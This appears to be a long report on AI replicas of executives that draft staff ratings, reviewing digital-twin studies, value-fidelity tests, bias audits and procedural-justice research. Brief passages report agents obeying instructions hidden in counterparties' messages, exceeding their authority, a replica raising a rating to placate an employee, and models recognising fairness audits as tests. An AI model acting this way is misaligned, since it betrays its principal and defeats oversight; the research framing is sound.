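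Zhang and Ma mainly examined whether a twin's answers measure the same thing as a person's. Some questions in a personality test are more closely linked to a trait than others. For example, talkativeness may be a strong sign of extraversion and energy a weaker one. The researchers checked whether these links were equally strong in people and in twins, a property known as metric invariance. Every comparison between people and twins failed this test, and more than half of the questions had significantly different links. If this carries over to staff ratings, Brandt and her replica could both give an employee a 4 for initiative, but her rating might be based on what he did unasked and the replica's on the confident tone of his emails.

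### Newer models and larger archives

Newer models have so far brought small and uneven gains. Peng and colleagues built their twins on GPT-4.1 and also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off produced the best correlation, 0.232. In the test on political parties, moving from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4 raised the average correlation from 0.190 to 0.222. Moving from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 lowered it slightly.

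Park's results have improved more. For twins with both interviews and surveys, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes a relative accuracy of 0.86 from an earlier version of the study, and the figures in the latest version work out to about 0.92. Some of the gain may come from changes other than the model.

The latest version also reverses one of the failures found by Peng's team, whose full twins answered more like the bare model than like the people they copied. Park's best-informed twins agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the bare model 64% of the time. Twins on the same model with only demographic facts agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the bare model 75% of the time, so the richer personal information clearly made the difference.

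An open model reached 75.2%, the best result in the study, after further training on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. A company could hardly copy this method, since it would need hundreds of other executives who had rated the same employees.

An executive's replica may not need an enormous archive. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Peng's team replaced a person's full set of answers, about 128,000 characters, with a summary a tenth as long, and the twins did about as well. Zhang and Ma found that a small set of relevant facts predicted personality nearly as well as all their data. A hundred of Brandt's past rating decisions would probably be more useful than ten years of her emails.

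These researchers also collected most of their data to learn about people. *Synthetic Personalities* notes that published work still lacked twins built from the mixed records companies already hold, such as customer databases. An executive's archive is a similar mixture. She wrote most of it to get something done, and little of it explains how she judges people.

### From survey respondents to executives

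One large test, *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026), did use real executives. It drew on 6,075 answers to a quarterly survey from 2002 to 2025, in which chief financial officers of public companies rated their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 played each executive, using a company profile, a web search limited to information public at the time and up to 12 of that person's earlier answers.

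The model predicted executives' answers better when it had more of their earlier answers. For executives with none, its predictions accounted for about 10% of the variation in what they said. With one to three earlier answers the figure was 33%, and with more than three it was 49%. The researchers then held the sample fixed and removed information from the prompt. The company profile and the web search together accounted for about 10% of the variation, while the executive's earlier answers accounted for 31% on their own. Without those answers, the model's scores for different executives had only about a quarter of the real spread.

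Even 49% may slightly overstate how well the method works. The data cover more than twenty years, so some of the model's accuracy comes from identifying gloomy quarters, although it could also tell executives apart within a quarter. The model also had each person's earlier answers to the same question. For Brandt's replica, the equivalent would be her few past reviews. Graham and colleagues add that chief financial officers have information a model can't get from public sources, such as pending orders. Brandt's phone call to Nadia is the same kind of private information.

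Public statements alone seem to be weak material for copying an executive's principles. Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, built virtual versions of 25 chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies. They used software to score how much each executive stressed values such as fairness and loyalty, based on interviews, news coverage and annual reports. When the virtual executives had only these texts, their answers to a standard moral questionnaire showed little consistent relation to the scores. When the researchers added the scores to the prompt, the correlations rose to between 0.60 and 0.67 for four of the five values, but that mostly shows that a model can follow a description. The real executives never took the questionnaire. The final stage compared 181 virtual executives with 307 ordinary people, so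 it can't show whether any virtual executive resembled the real one.

Survey respondents are therefore only a partial substitute for executives. The studies are good evidence that the method produces twins that drift towards the bare model's answers, give too few extreme answers, and improve most when they have the same person's answers to closely related questions. There is no obvious reason why twins of chief executives would behave differently. Executives may be slightly easier to copy, since the twins in the 19 studies were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

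The scores themselves don't carry over to staff evaluations, because survey respondents were describing their own opinions, whereas a boss who rates an employee is responding to evidence about someone else. A replica that sees the same evidence as the boss may agree with her far more often than a twin agrees with a survey respondent, but it may do worse than any of these averages suggest if it lacks the decisive fact, as with Nadia.

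### How well people predict each other

An imperfect replica can still be useful, and people are often poor at predicting one another. Doctors rely on relatives to say what an unconscious patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies of such surrogates and found that they predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates who had been chosen by the patient, or who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand, were no more accurate than others.

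Supervisors often disagree about the same employee. In *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996) combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of a person's overall performance. Supervisors agreed more with their own earlier ratings than with each other's. Shen (2014), who defends the estimate against critics who think it is too low, reports that it is based on 40 samples with 14,650 employees. Two supervisors can disagree without either being wrong, because they may have seen different parts of the employee's work.

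Much of a rating depends on who gives it. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed ratings of two samples of managers (2,350 and 2,142 people), each rated by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and one further rater. In both samples, individual raters' tendencies accounted for more than half of the variation in ratings, more than the performance of the person rated did. A perfectly faithful replica would copy these tendencies, along with any favouritism. Whether the rater was a boss or a peer mattered less, though *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* disputes the conclusion that it hardly matters.

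The figure of 0.52 gives companies something to aim for. If a replica's ratings correlate with Brandt's at about that level, the company could have got equally close to her view by asking another manager. (The 0.20 from the 19 studies isn't comparable, because it concerns people's answers about themselves.)

A company could run the missing test itself. Brandt would rate 60 employees before seeing any drafts, and rate some of them again a few weeks later to measure her consistency. Another manager, the replica, and the same model without Brandt's records would each rate the same employees from the same files. If the model without her records matches Brandt's ratings as well as the replica does, the replica has learned how she writes but not how she judges people.

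## Testing whether a replica follows its principal's values

Value fidelity is the extent to which a replica acts on its principal's reasons and priorities, including in cases unlike any in the principal's record. Agreement with the principal's past ratings can't establish it, because different reasons often lead to the same rating. If Brandt's replica gave 60 employees ratings close to hers, it might still be rewarding things she doesn't care about.

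### Two reasons that fit the same record

Suppose everyone Brandt rated 4 or 5 kept their customers happy and sent her short, upbeat progress reports, while everyone she rated 2 lost customers and sent long, gloomy ones. Brandt cares about the customers, but a replica that rewarded upbeat reports would have given all the same ratings. Its ratings would differ from hers only when someone like Nadia saves a customer and writes a gloomy report about how it nearly left. The replica would rate her 2, and the company could not have predicted this error from the replica's past results.

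A larger record helps if some of the cases break the pattern. But no amount of behaviour can settle whether a pattern in someone's decisions reflects a value or a mistake, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R is what she wants, and the planner p turns what she wants into actions, with all her biases and errors. An observer sees only her policy π, which is what she does in each situation. A pair fits the person if

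p(R) = π

Any values R can fit Brandt's ratings if paired with the right planner, the process that turns her values into ratings. She might want exactly the ratings she gives and choose them perfectly, want the opposite and get it wrong every time, or want nothing and give these ratings by reflex. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these absurd ones are simpler than a realistic account of her aims and failings.

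The proof assumes that the observer can already predict everything Brandt does, so it doesn't rule out a replica that only has to predict her. The proof matters if the company wants the replica to leave out her mistakes, because someone must first decide which of her decisions were mistakes. The company can't determine that by observing her, but it can ask her.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

When two reasons explain a person's choices equally well, language models often infer the wrong one. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Value Benchmark* using "deep" values, such as justice or avoiding harm, and "shallow" preferences, such as formal or informal language. Crowdworkers confirmed that people distinguish between the two.

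The test has two stages. A model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that one user made between AI products. The user might always prefer a product that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally, so either feature explains every choice. The researchers then swap the pairing. The model has to predict whether the user would pick a product that avoids harm and writes informally or one that promotes justice and writes formally. The score is the deep value generalization rate:

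DVGR = predictions that follow the value ÷ all predictions

A model that always follows the value scores 1, one that always follows the style scores 0, and guessing scores 0.5.

Nine models averaged 0.30 over 104,725 predictions, which means they followed the style 70% of the time. Their individual scores ranged from about 0.23 to 0.40. Showing a model 40 choices instead of five made no difference, which makes sense because the extra choices had the same two explanations. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Having models reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, and their written reasoning often focused on surface features. Telling models to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33.

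The models did much better when the researchers told them which values were at stake. They could then match the options to the values accurately, so their main difficulty was inferring values from choices. This is a reason for Brandt's company to have her write down why she gave each rating, since the replica may not be able to infer her values from even a hundred unexplained ratings.

Ashkinaze and colleagues deliberately built a worst case, so the score of 0.30 doesn't mean that a replica would misjudge 70% of employees. In real life, values and styles rarely go together perfectly, and a user who always picks formal language may like the formality itself. They also didn't measure how well people infer a value from the same examples. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and none had further training for the task. The method is more useful to a company than the score, because the company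 can build the same kind of swapped cases for its own executive.

### Missed values and outdated instructions

A model given an explicit description of someone's values may not act on it. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from "survival" (putting security first) to self-expression. The personas discussed subjects such as remote work and unions in nearly 3,900 conversations, and another model judged which values they expressed.

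In their first two conversations, 44% of the personas running on GPT-4o clearly expressed their assigned values, as did 45% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% on the small open model Gemma-4-E4B. Between 2% and 6% changed position later. These percentages are rough because a model did the judging. But if replicas behave similarly, a company that only checks for drift could miss a stable replica that had the wrong values from the start.

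Personas with a persuasive style did worst, with odds of missing their assigned values three to five times those of the comparison group. This is a problem for replicas of executives, who are usually persuasive. Removing demographic details seemed to help, raising the share of personas that matched their assigned values to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini. However, this test used only 82 personas, spread evenly across the combinations of values, whereas the full sample had many moderates, whom the models portrayed badly. Some of the improvement may come from this different mix. Leaving Brandt's age and background out of the prompt still takes little effort to try.

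A replica that doesn't adopt its principal's values may apply the underlying model's values instead. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) found that three models consistently prioritized exploration and growth over benevolence and connection when weighing dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. A replica with those priorities might judge that Nadia should have looked after her own target.

Executives also change their minds. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models that negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the terms partway through, for example by raising the lowest refund the agent could accept. Of the agreements that models reached after such a change, 13% met the old terms but not the new ones. Brandt's replica would make the same mistake if it kept rewarding new contracts after she had told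 it to put existing customers first. Across all agreements, 48% breached at least one duty to the principal, such as staying within the agent's authority or keeping a secret. The best model's rate was 18%.

A companion test, *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), had agents make bookings, and they coped better with outdated information. Adding an old preference that contradicted a newer one raised violations of the current preference only from 19% to 21%, which could be chance. But when the user's notes said that a preference was undecided and that the agent should ask, agents asked in only 46% of cases. If Brandt hasn't decided how much a saved customer should count against a missed target, her replica should ask her instead of guessing. The models in both tests were open-weight, with reasoning turned off or set low, so the best current models may do better. Bookings and refunds also have clearer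 right answers than performance reviews.

Replicas also have a loyalty problem. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that most AI agents serve the person they are talking to, but some have to represent a principal who isn't in the conversation. If Nadia objects to her rating and the replica raises it to please her, the replica no longer represents Brandt. An employee might also try to manipulate the replica by hiding an instruction in a self-assessment. In the negotiation test, agents obeyed instructions hidden in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained them, depending on the model.

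### Three things a replica could be faithful to

Before a company tests a replica's values, it has to decide what the replica should be faithful to. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several possible goals for an AI system. Two of them are a person's revealed preferences, which show in what she does, and her informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. Someone who holds an office also has duties that don't depend on her preferences. This gives three targets for a replica:

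| Target | What it means for Nadia's rating | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the executive would do | The rating Brandt would give today | Ratings she gives without seeing the replica's |
| What she would endorse on reflection | The rating she would give after learning all the facts and looking at her own habits | Her considered answers, with reasons |
| What the office requires | The rating any chief executive of this company ought to give | The company's criteria, the law and the views of those affected |

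The first target is the easiest to test, but it includes everything Brandt does in haste or ignorance. The second removes those errors but can't guarantee fairness because, as Gabriel notes, a rational and fully informed person may still want to harm others. The second is also hard to define. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that people's values sometimes change for reasons other than learning, in which case the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones.

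That paper recommends holding AI systems to standards that suit their task and role, rather than to one person's preferences. *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts* (2025) considers a similar idea for AI assistants inside companies, which could help employees meet the responsibilities of their roles. But such standards are often vague, and companies employ executives partly to use their judgement in cases the standards don't cover. There is little reason to give a replica the executive's name if it follows only the requirements of the office.

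The right target for a replica depends on how people use it. Uber's staff consult Dara AI to find out how Khosrowshahi will react, so it should predict his actual reactions, including his unreasonable objections. A rating that affects someone's pay should meet the requirements of the executive's office, regardless of how the executive would have rated that person.

### An executive who favours people like himself

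These targets conflict when an executive is biased. In another invented case, Martin Hale runs an engineering company with 3,000 employees. He started out on building sites, and without realising it he rates people who did the same half a point higher, on average, than equally good colleagues. Few of the women in the company have worked on sites, so this bias also puts women at a disadvantage.

Hale reviews only eight people a year, so his bias does limited damage. A replica trained on his reviews could learn the half-point difference and apply it across the company. If a third of the staff have worked on sites, the other 2,000 would then get lower ratings than equally good colleagues. Human managers have biases too, but 300 managers are unlikely to share the same one, so an employee whom one manager undervalues may do better under the next. The replica would apply Hale's bias to her wherever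 she worked in the company.

The bias could also spread to the managers who read the replica's drafts. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports experiments in which people who worked with a biased algorithm became more biased themselves. This effect was as large as the accuracy gained from working with an accurate algorithm, but people thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less.

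Suppose the company removes the half point, even though this makes the replica less faithful to Hale. An engineer who has never worked on a site now gets a 4 and a message in Hale's voice that praises her work, when Hale would have given her a 3. The rating is fairer than his, but the message misrepresents what he thinks.

Hale may not want to favour former site workers, and he might agree to the correction if he knew about the bias. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue that algorithms that learn from people's behaviour fail to reflect their preferences when psychological biases affect their decisions. Seeing the replica's ratings sorted by career background might convince Hale, since participants in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024) saw more bias in algorithms than in themselves and corrected an algorithm's decisions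 more readily than their own. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, this happened even when researchers showed participants their own ratings and told them an algorithm had produced them.

If Hale accepts the correction, the replica can speak for his considered view, though it still shouldn't tell the engineer that he has read her work. He might instead defend the pattern by saying that site experience makes people better engineers. The company could check that claim against its project results. If the claim is wrong and Hale won't give it up, the company should correct the ratings and issue them in its own name, because they would no longer reflect his views.

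### A proposed verification procedure

There appears to be no established test of whether a replica follows its executive's values. The procedure proposed below combines methods from these studies, adding tests of values to the simpler comparison of ratings. It hasn't been tried as a whole.

1. The company writes down which target it is testing and what counts as a serious disagreement, such as a gap of two points or any gap that changes someone's pay.
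2. Brandt rates a random sample of real cases from the same files as the replica, before she sees its drafts.
3. Brandt and the replica both rate invented cases in which her priorities conflict with each other or with their usual surface signs.
4. The replica rates identical cases in which only the employee's group differs, such as sex, ethnicity or career background.
5. Brandt and the replica rate some cases again a few weeks later, and the replica also rates reworded versions.
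6. The same model without Brandt's records rates all the cases.
7. The company repeats the tests whenever the model changes. When the strategy changes, Brandt also rates the cases again.

For the third step, the company could write four versions of Nadia's case, in which she either saves or loses the customer and her report is either upbeat or gloomy. The replica's rating should depend on whether she saves the customer, not on the tone of her report. Brandt has to rate all four versions too, because she may care about tone more than she admits. Other cases should be ones where Brandt's old and new strategies lead to different answers, to show whether the replica is still following the old one.

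A test that changes only the employee's group can fail because models can often detect that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five recent models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and patients, varying only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference between groups. But when models compared otherwise identical applications side by side, they ranked them as tied every time, even when the only difference was a hobby. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, so these ties don't show how a model treats people in ordinary work.

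The company should therefore show the replica each version in a separate session, or hide the versions among cases of different quality. To check that its test is sensitive enough, it should also secretly lower one group's ratings by a known amount and see whether the analysis detects the gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a gap of 0.50 standard deviations in one set of rankings, they recovered 0.48, but they couldn't reliably tell a planted gap of 0.10 from none. The company should also test cues other than names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects. For Hale's replica, a mention of years on building sites may matter far more than a woman's name.

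The bare model may match Brandt's ratings on ordinary cases just by staying close to the usual rating, as models often did with personality scores in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026). It should therefore rate the invented cases too, since it has no information about her unusual priorities.

### How many cases are enough

If the replica seriously disagrees with Brandt in a share p of all cases, the chance of finding no serious disagreement in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the company needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

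(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 5%, n is 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485. For a limit of 1%, n is 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains a shortcut that surgeons use for complications they haven't yet seen. When n is above 30, the upper limit is about 3/n, which gives 5.1% for 59 cases and 1.0% for 299. If the replica drafts 200 ratings a quarter, a 5% rate would mean ten serious disagreements and a 1% rate would mean two.

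Both figures hold only if the test finds no serious disagreements. One serious disagreement in 59 cases raises the upper limit to about 7.8%, and the company can't then add cases until the result looks better. To allow for one serious disagreement and still keep the upper limit below 5%, it has to plan for 93 cases from the start.

Good replicas will often fail such a strict test. A replica that seriously disagrees with Brandt in 1% of all cases has a 45% chance of doing so at least once in a 59-case test. Brandt's own inconsistency makes passing even harder. If she would seriously disagree with her own earlier rating in 2% of cases, a replica that matched her as well as she matches herself would fail about 70% of the time.

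The cases must also be independent and representative of the replica's work. Ten rewordings of Nadia's case count as one case. The invented cases don't count towards the 59 because they are deliberately unusual. Since Brandt reviews only eight people a year, she would need more than seven years to collect 59 real reviews and more than 37 to collect 299. To finish sooner, she would have to rate people she barely knows from their files, which isn't quite how she judges the people who report to her.

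A good overall result can also hide problems in a small group. If six of the 59 employees were on parental leave and the replica agreed with Brandt on all six, the true rate of serious disagreement for people on leave could still be as high as 39%.

### Who should judge the result

Even 299 agreements wouldn't show that the ratings are right. When Brandt doesn't know an employee, she and the replica both rely on the file, so a missing fact can lead them to the same mistake. They can also agree on every test case for different reasons if no case was designed to tell those reasons apart. And Brandt may rate more carefully when she knows it's a test than she does at the end of a busy quarter.

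The first target is what Brandt would do, and only she can supply the ratings for it. Someone else should choose the cases and compare the results, because both she and the replica's builders would like the replica to pass. The second target is what she would endorse on reflection, which requires someone to show her the patterns in her ratings and ask her to defend them.

Brandt shouldn't decide whether the replica meets the requirements of her office, because her own judgement is also in question. The decision could go instead to a panel of people who don't report to her, such as board members, staff representatives and someone who knows the work. The panel's membership will affect what it finds. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, people reviewed scores from a biased hiring system, and those with more positive attitudes towards the applicants appeared more likely to notice and correct the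 bias. The panel should therefore include people from the groups the replica might undervalue.

Like Brandt, panel members should rate the cases before they see the replica's drafts. Knowing Brandt well does little to qualify someone for the panel. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier test in which people who knew someone judged whether they were chatting with a human or an AI imitation of that person. A replica could pass such a test by reproducing Brandt's jokes and turns of phrase without sharing any of her priorities. The panel also needs the power to suspend the replica, because otherwise Brandt could ignore what the panel finds out about her.

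## What makes workers accept an evaluation as fair

Even if a panel found Helen Brandt's replica accurate and free of bias, Nadia could still think her rating unfair. People judge a decision partly by its result and partly by how it was made. Psychologists call the perceived fairness of the process procedural justice. They have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in courts, police work and workplaces where humans made the decisions. Newer experiments replace the human with a generic AI evaluator, but not with a copy of a particular boss.

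### Control over the process

The field began with the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, who compared ways of settling disputes. They distinguished process control, which is influence over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears, from decision control, which is influence over the outcome. Two people who negotiate have both. In a trial where each side has a lawyer, they choose what to argue but the judge decides the outcome. If an investigator gathers the facts and then rules, they have neither. MacCoun (2005) reports in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* that when Thibaut and Walker described such procedures to American students without legal labels, a strong majority thought the one with an advocate for each side was the fairest.

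A replica that rates Nadia from her sales figures works like the investigator, because she doesn't choose the evidence and learns what counted against her only when she reads the rating. If she could submit her own account of the quarter before the replica rated her, she would have some process control, though no say over the rating itself.

In the 1980s New Jersey sent smaller car-accident lawsuits to informal arbitration hearings to relieve its courts, but officials underestimated how much people wanted to be heard. Cases took longer to finish, and private settlements fell from 92% to 45% because people who would once have settled now wanted a hearing. MacCoun reports that their most common reason was to "tell my side of the story". In a later study of federal arbitration in nine states, how fair litigants thought the process was predicted whether they accepted an award better than the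 size of the award did (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20).

Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that people want to speak because it may get them a better result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* by giving 179 undergraduates a task with a goal to meet. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards could no longer change the goal, but they still thought the procedure fairer than did those who had no chance to speak. The students' sense of control explained only part of why speaking made the procedure seem fairer.

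Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Decision Control and Process Control Effects on Procedural Fairness Judgments* describes one in which 119 students, who believed they were in conflict with one another, judged a hearing fairer when they could influence its content, whether or not its decision was binding. In *Action or Opportunity*, an experiment with 100 students, the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. This suggests that Brandt's company could make its reviews feel fairer by adding a comment box, even if most employees leave it blank. It is unclear whether this would still work if employees knew that only software read the comments.

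### Treatment as a sign of standing

If speaking feels fair even when it can't change the decision, people must value it for something other than influence. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed that people look to procedures for signs of whether they are full or second-class members of a group. In their theory, people judge whether an authority means well and will consider their needs ("trust in benevolence"), whether it decides after examining the facts fully and openly ("neutrality"), and whether it treats them with the respect due to a full member ("status recognition").

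*Procedural Context and Culture* (Lind, Tyler and Huo, 1997) reports two studies. In one, 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong recalled a recent dispute. In the other, American and Japanese students rated ways of settling an imaginary one. In both studies, people who felt they had a voice thought the procedure fairer, and the three judgements appeared to account for the link. Trust in benevolence mattered more when a third party stepped in than when the two sides dealt with each other directly. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to worry more about the motives of someone with power over them, which gives employees the same reason to worry about whoever rates them.

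Many people expect software to be impartial, so an AI evaluator could seem neutral, but status recognition is harder for it to provide. If software writes "we value your work", an employee who knows software wrote it may not conclude that anyone values it. According to Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996), people work out their status in a group from how its important representatives treat them. Employees might not see software as a representative at all, and might even take its use as a sign of low status, because the company didn't think them worth an hour of a manager's time. A replica that speaks as the chief executive has a better claim to represent the company, which may help or may make a cold message hurt more.

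Respectful treatment also matters more to some people than to others. *Cultural Values and Authority Relations* reports four studies in which people who were less accepting of large differences in power gave more weight to how authorities treated them. Those who were more accepting of such differences focused more on whether the outcome favoured them. Staff in one office of a multinational company could therefore resent an AI evaluator that staff in another office hardly mind.

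### Leventhal's six rules applied to an AI evaluator

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal listed the rules that people seem to use when they judge whether a procedure is fair. It should be consistent, suppress bias, use accurate information, allow correction, represent the people it affects and be ethical. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (Robert, Pierce et al., 2020) uses his list to discuss AI that manages staff.

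Consistency means applying the same standards to everyone and keeping them stable over time. Software has an advantage because it doesn't get tired or bored after reviewing many files, but an update to the underlying model can change the standard abruptly. Consistency also wouldn't help Nadia, because her problem is that the company applied its normal rule to an unusual quarter.

Bias suppression is the rule that a decision-maker's interests and prejudices should not affect the decision. An AI evaluator has no friendships with staff, but it can pick up prejudices from the people it learns from, as a replica of Martin Hale would, and it has biases of its own. It could satisfy the rule only if someone keeps testing it for both kinds of bias.

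On accuracy, software can read the whole file but nothing outside it. Brandt's phone call isn't in the file, so including it would require a person, or at least asking Nadia.

Correctability requires a way to reverse bad decisions, and the hard part is deciding when to change a rating. A model doesn't correct errors by changing a rating after every confident complaint, and it will repeat them if it recalculates the rating from the same file. Robert and colleagues give the example of a dismissed worker, who would think it fairer to appeal to a third party than to the supervisor who dismissed her. If Nadia can complain only to the replica that rated her, she is in much the same position as a worker who can appeal only to that supervisor.

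The last two rules depend almost entirely on the company. Representativeness means that the concerns of everyone affected shape the procedure. Sales staff might, for example, help decide how much a saved customer should count. Ethicality rules out deceit and spying, so whether the company follows it depends on which private messages it lets the software read and what it tells staff about who, or what, judged them.

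The management researcher Jason Colquitt later divided fairness into four dimensions. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) used them to organise a meta-analysis three times the size of the largest earlier one. Distributive justice concerns whether Nadia's rating matches her work, and procedural justice concerns the process that produced it. Interpersonal justice is whether she is treated with respect, and informational justice is whether she gets an adequate and honest explanation. Many experiments measure only one or two of these dimensions, so an AI evaluator can look fair in one and unfair in another without the results contradicting each other.

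### Early experiments comparing AI and human evaluators

Lee (2018), in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, asked people about four managerial decisions made by either a human manager or an algorithm. People thought the two equally fair for assigning tasks and scheduling shifts, but for hiring and evaluating performance they thought the algorithm less fair and trusted it less. They doubted that it had the intuition or subjective judgement these decisions need, and some found the idea of being evaluated by a machine dehumanising.

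*When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) examined one reason for this in four laboratory experiments with 798 people in total and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. People thought identical personnel decisions were less fair when they came from an algorithm than when they came from a human. They assumed that the algorithm had reduced the employee to numbers and ignored context, and so had used less accurate information. That assumption would be correct in Nadia's case.

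In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) varied the decision-maker and the outcome across six areas of personnel management. People generally felt that humans treated them with more respect than an AI did. They also felt more respected when the decision went their way, and on some measures they preferred a favourable decision from an AI to an unfavourable one from a human.

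Many experiments in this field use hypothetical scenarios or a pretend AI, so participants react to the idea of AI rather than to anything a machine did. The tasks are also often unfamiliar, so participants have no idea what rating they deserve.

### Lower pay from an AI manager

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, tried to fix these problems by building a workplace inside the video game Minecraft. They recruited 382 people who already played the game. In each of three ten-minute rounds, a worker tried to make an iron pickaxe, which takes several steps and allows different strategies. A manager then rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively. Workers had rated their own skill on the same scale beforehand. In every round they reported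 how motivated they felt and how fair they found the evaluation.

The researchers randomly assigned each worker one of four kinds of manager. Human managers were other players who had finished the training first. A rule-based AI used human-defined principles to judge how quickly the worker progressed towards the pickaxe. A decision-tree AI was trained on crowdworkers' assessments of gameplay videos. In the fourth group, a human manager saw the rule-based AI's recommendation before giving a rating, but the researchers told the workers only that their manager was human.

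| Manager | Beginner / intermediate / advanced | Average bonus per round | Fairness, compared with human | Motivation, compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% / 32% / 46% | 29¢ | – | – |
| Human with AI advice | 17% / 52% / 31% | 26¢ | −0.31 (−0.63 to 0.01) | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.08) |
| Rule-based AI | 11% / 88% / 1% | 18¢ | 0.00 (−0.33 to 0.33) | −0.07 (−0.20 to 0.05) |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% / 52% / 1% | 11¢ | −0.41 (−0.70 to −0.11) | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) |

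The last two columns show regression coefficients, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than human managers did, but workers thought its evaluations just as fair on average, and their motivation did not clearly fall. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a weaker reaction to disappointment. Workers with human managers thought an evaluation much less fair when it fell below their view of their own skill. With the rule-based AI, this effect was about half as strong. People may see less disrespect in a low rating from software because they don't think software intends anything by it. When a human manager had taken the AI's advice, workers reacted to disappointment much as they did with an ordinary human manager. So if a manager signs evaluations that an AI drafted, employees may react to a low rating as they would to any other low rating from a manager.

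Workers don't accept every machine evaluation as fair. The decision-tree AI paid about 60% less than human managers and rated nearly half of its workers as beginners, who received no bonus. Workers thought it less fair, and their motivation dropped. The harsher ratings, the way it judged people, or both could explain this.

There are reasons to be cautious about the rule-based AI's success. It paid less mainly because it rated almost everybody as intermediate, and GPT-5-mini showed the same crowding into the middle rating with chief executives. The rule-based AI gave hardly any top ratings, but it also left only 11% of workers with nothing, compared with 23% under human managers. Workers may have stayed calm partly because it rated few of them as beginners. The human managers it was compared with were also generous. They earned 50 cents a round whatever they decided, and they rated 46% of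 workers as advanced, when only 31% had put themselves in that category.

The stakes were also low. Over three rounds, the average worker under the rule-based AI earned 33 cents less, in a session that paid everyone $7.80 regardless. The experiment also doesn't establish that motivation didn't fall under the rule-based AI, because the confidence interval includes a drop as large as the one measured under the decision-tree AI. The workers couldn't talk to one another, whereas colleagues in a real company might compare bonuses and get angry together.

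### Whether people value procedure only for correcting errors

The students who spoke after the goal was set benefited from a procedure that couldn't improve their outcome. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) looked for the same effect in automated hiring in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each of 1,919 American job seekers chose eight times between two systems that might judge their application. The systems differed in who made the decision and in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). They also differed in whether they offered a meaningful explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after a rejection, or an independent audit for bias.

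Because the features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one raised the chance that people would choose a system.

| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from AI, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| A human decides among those the AI lets through, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
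| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
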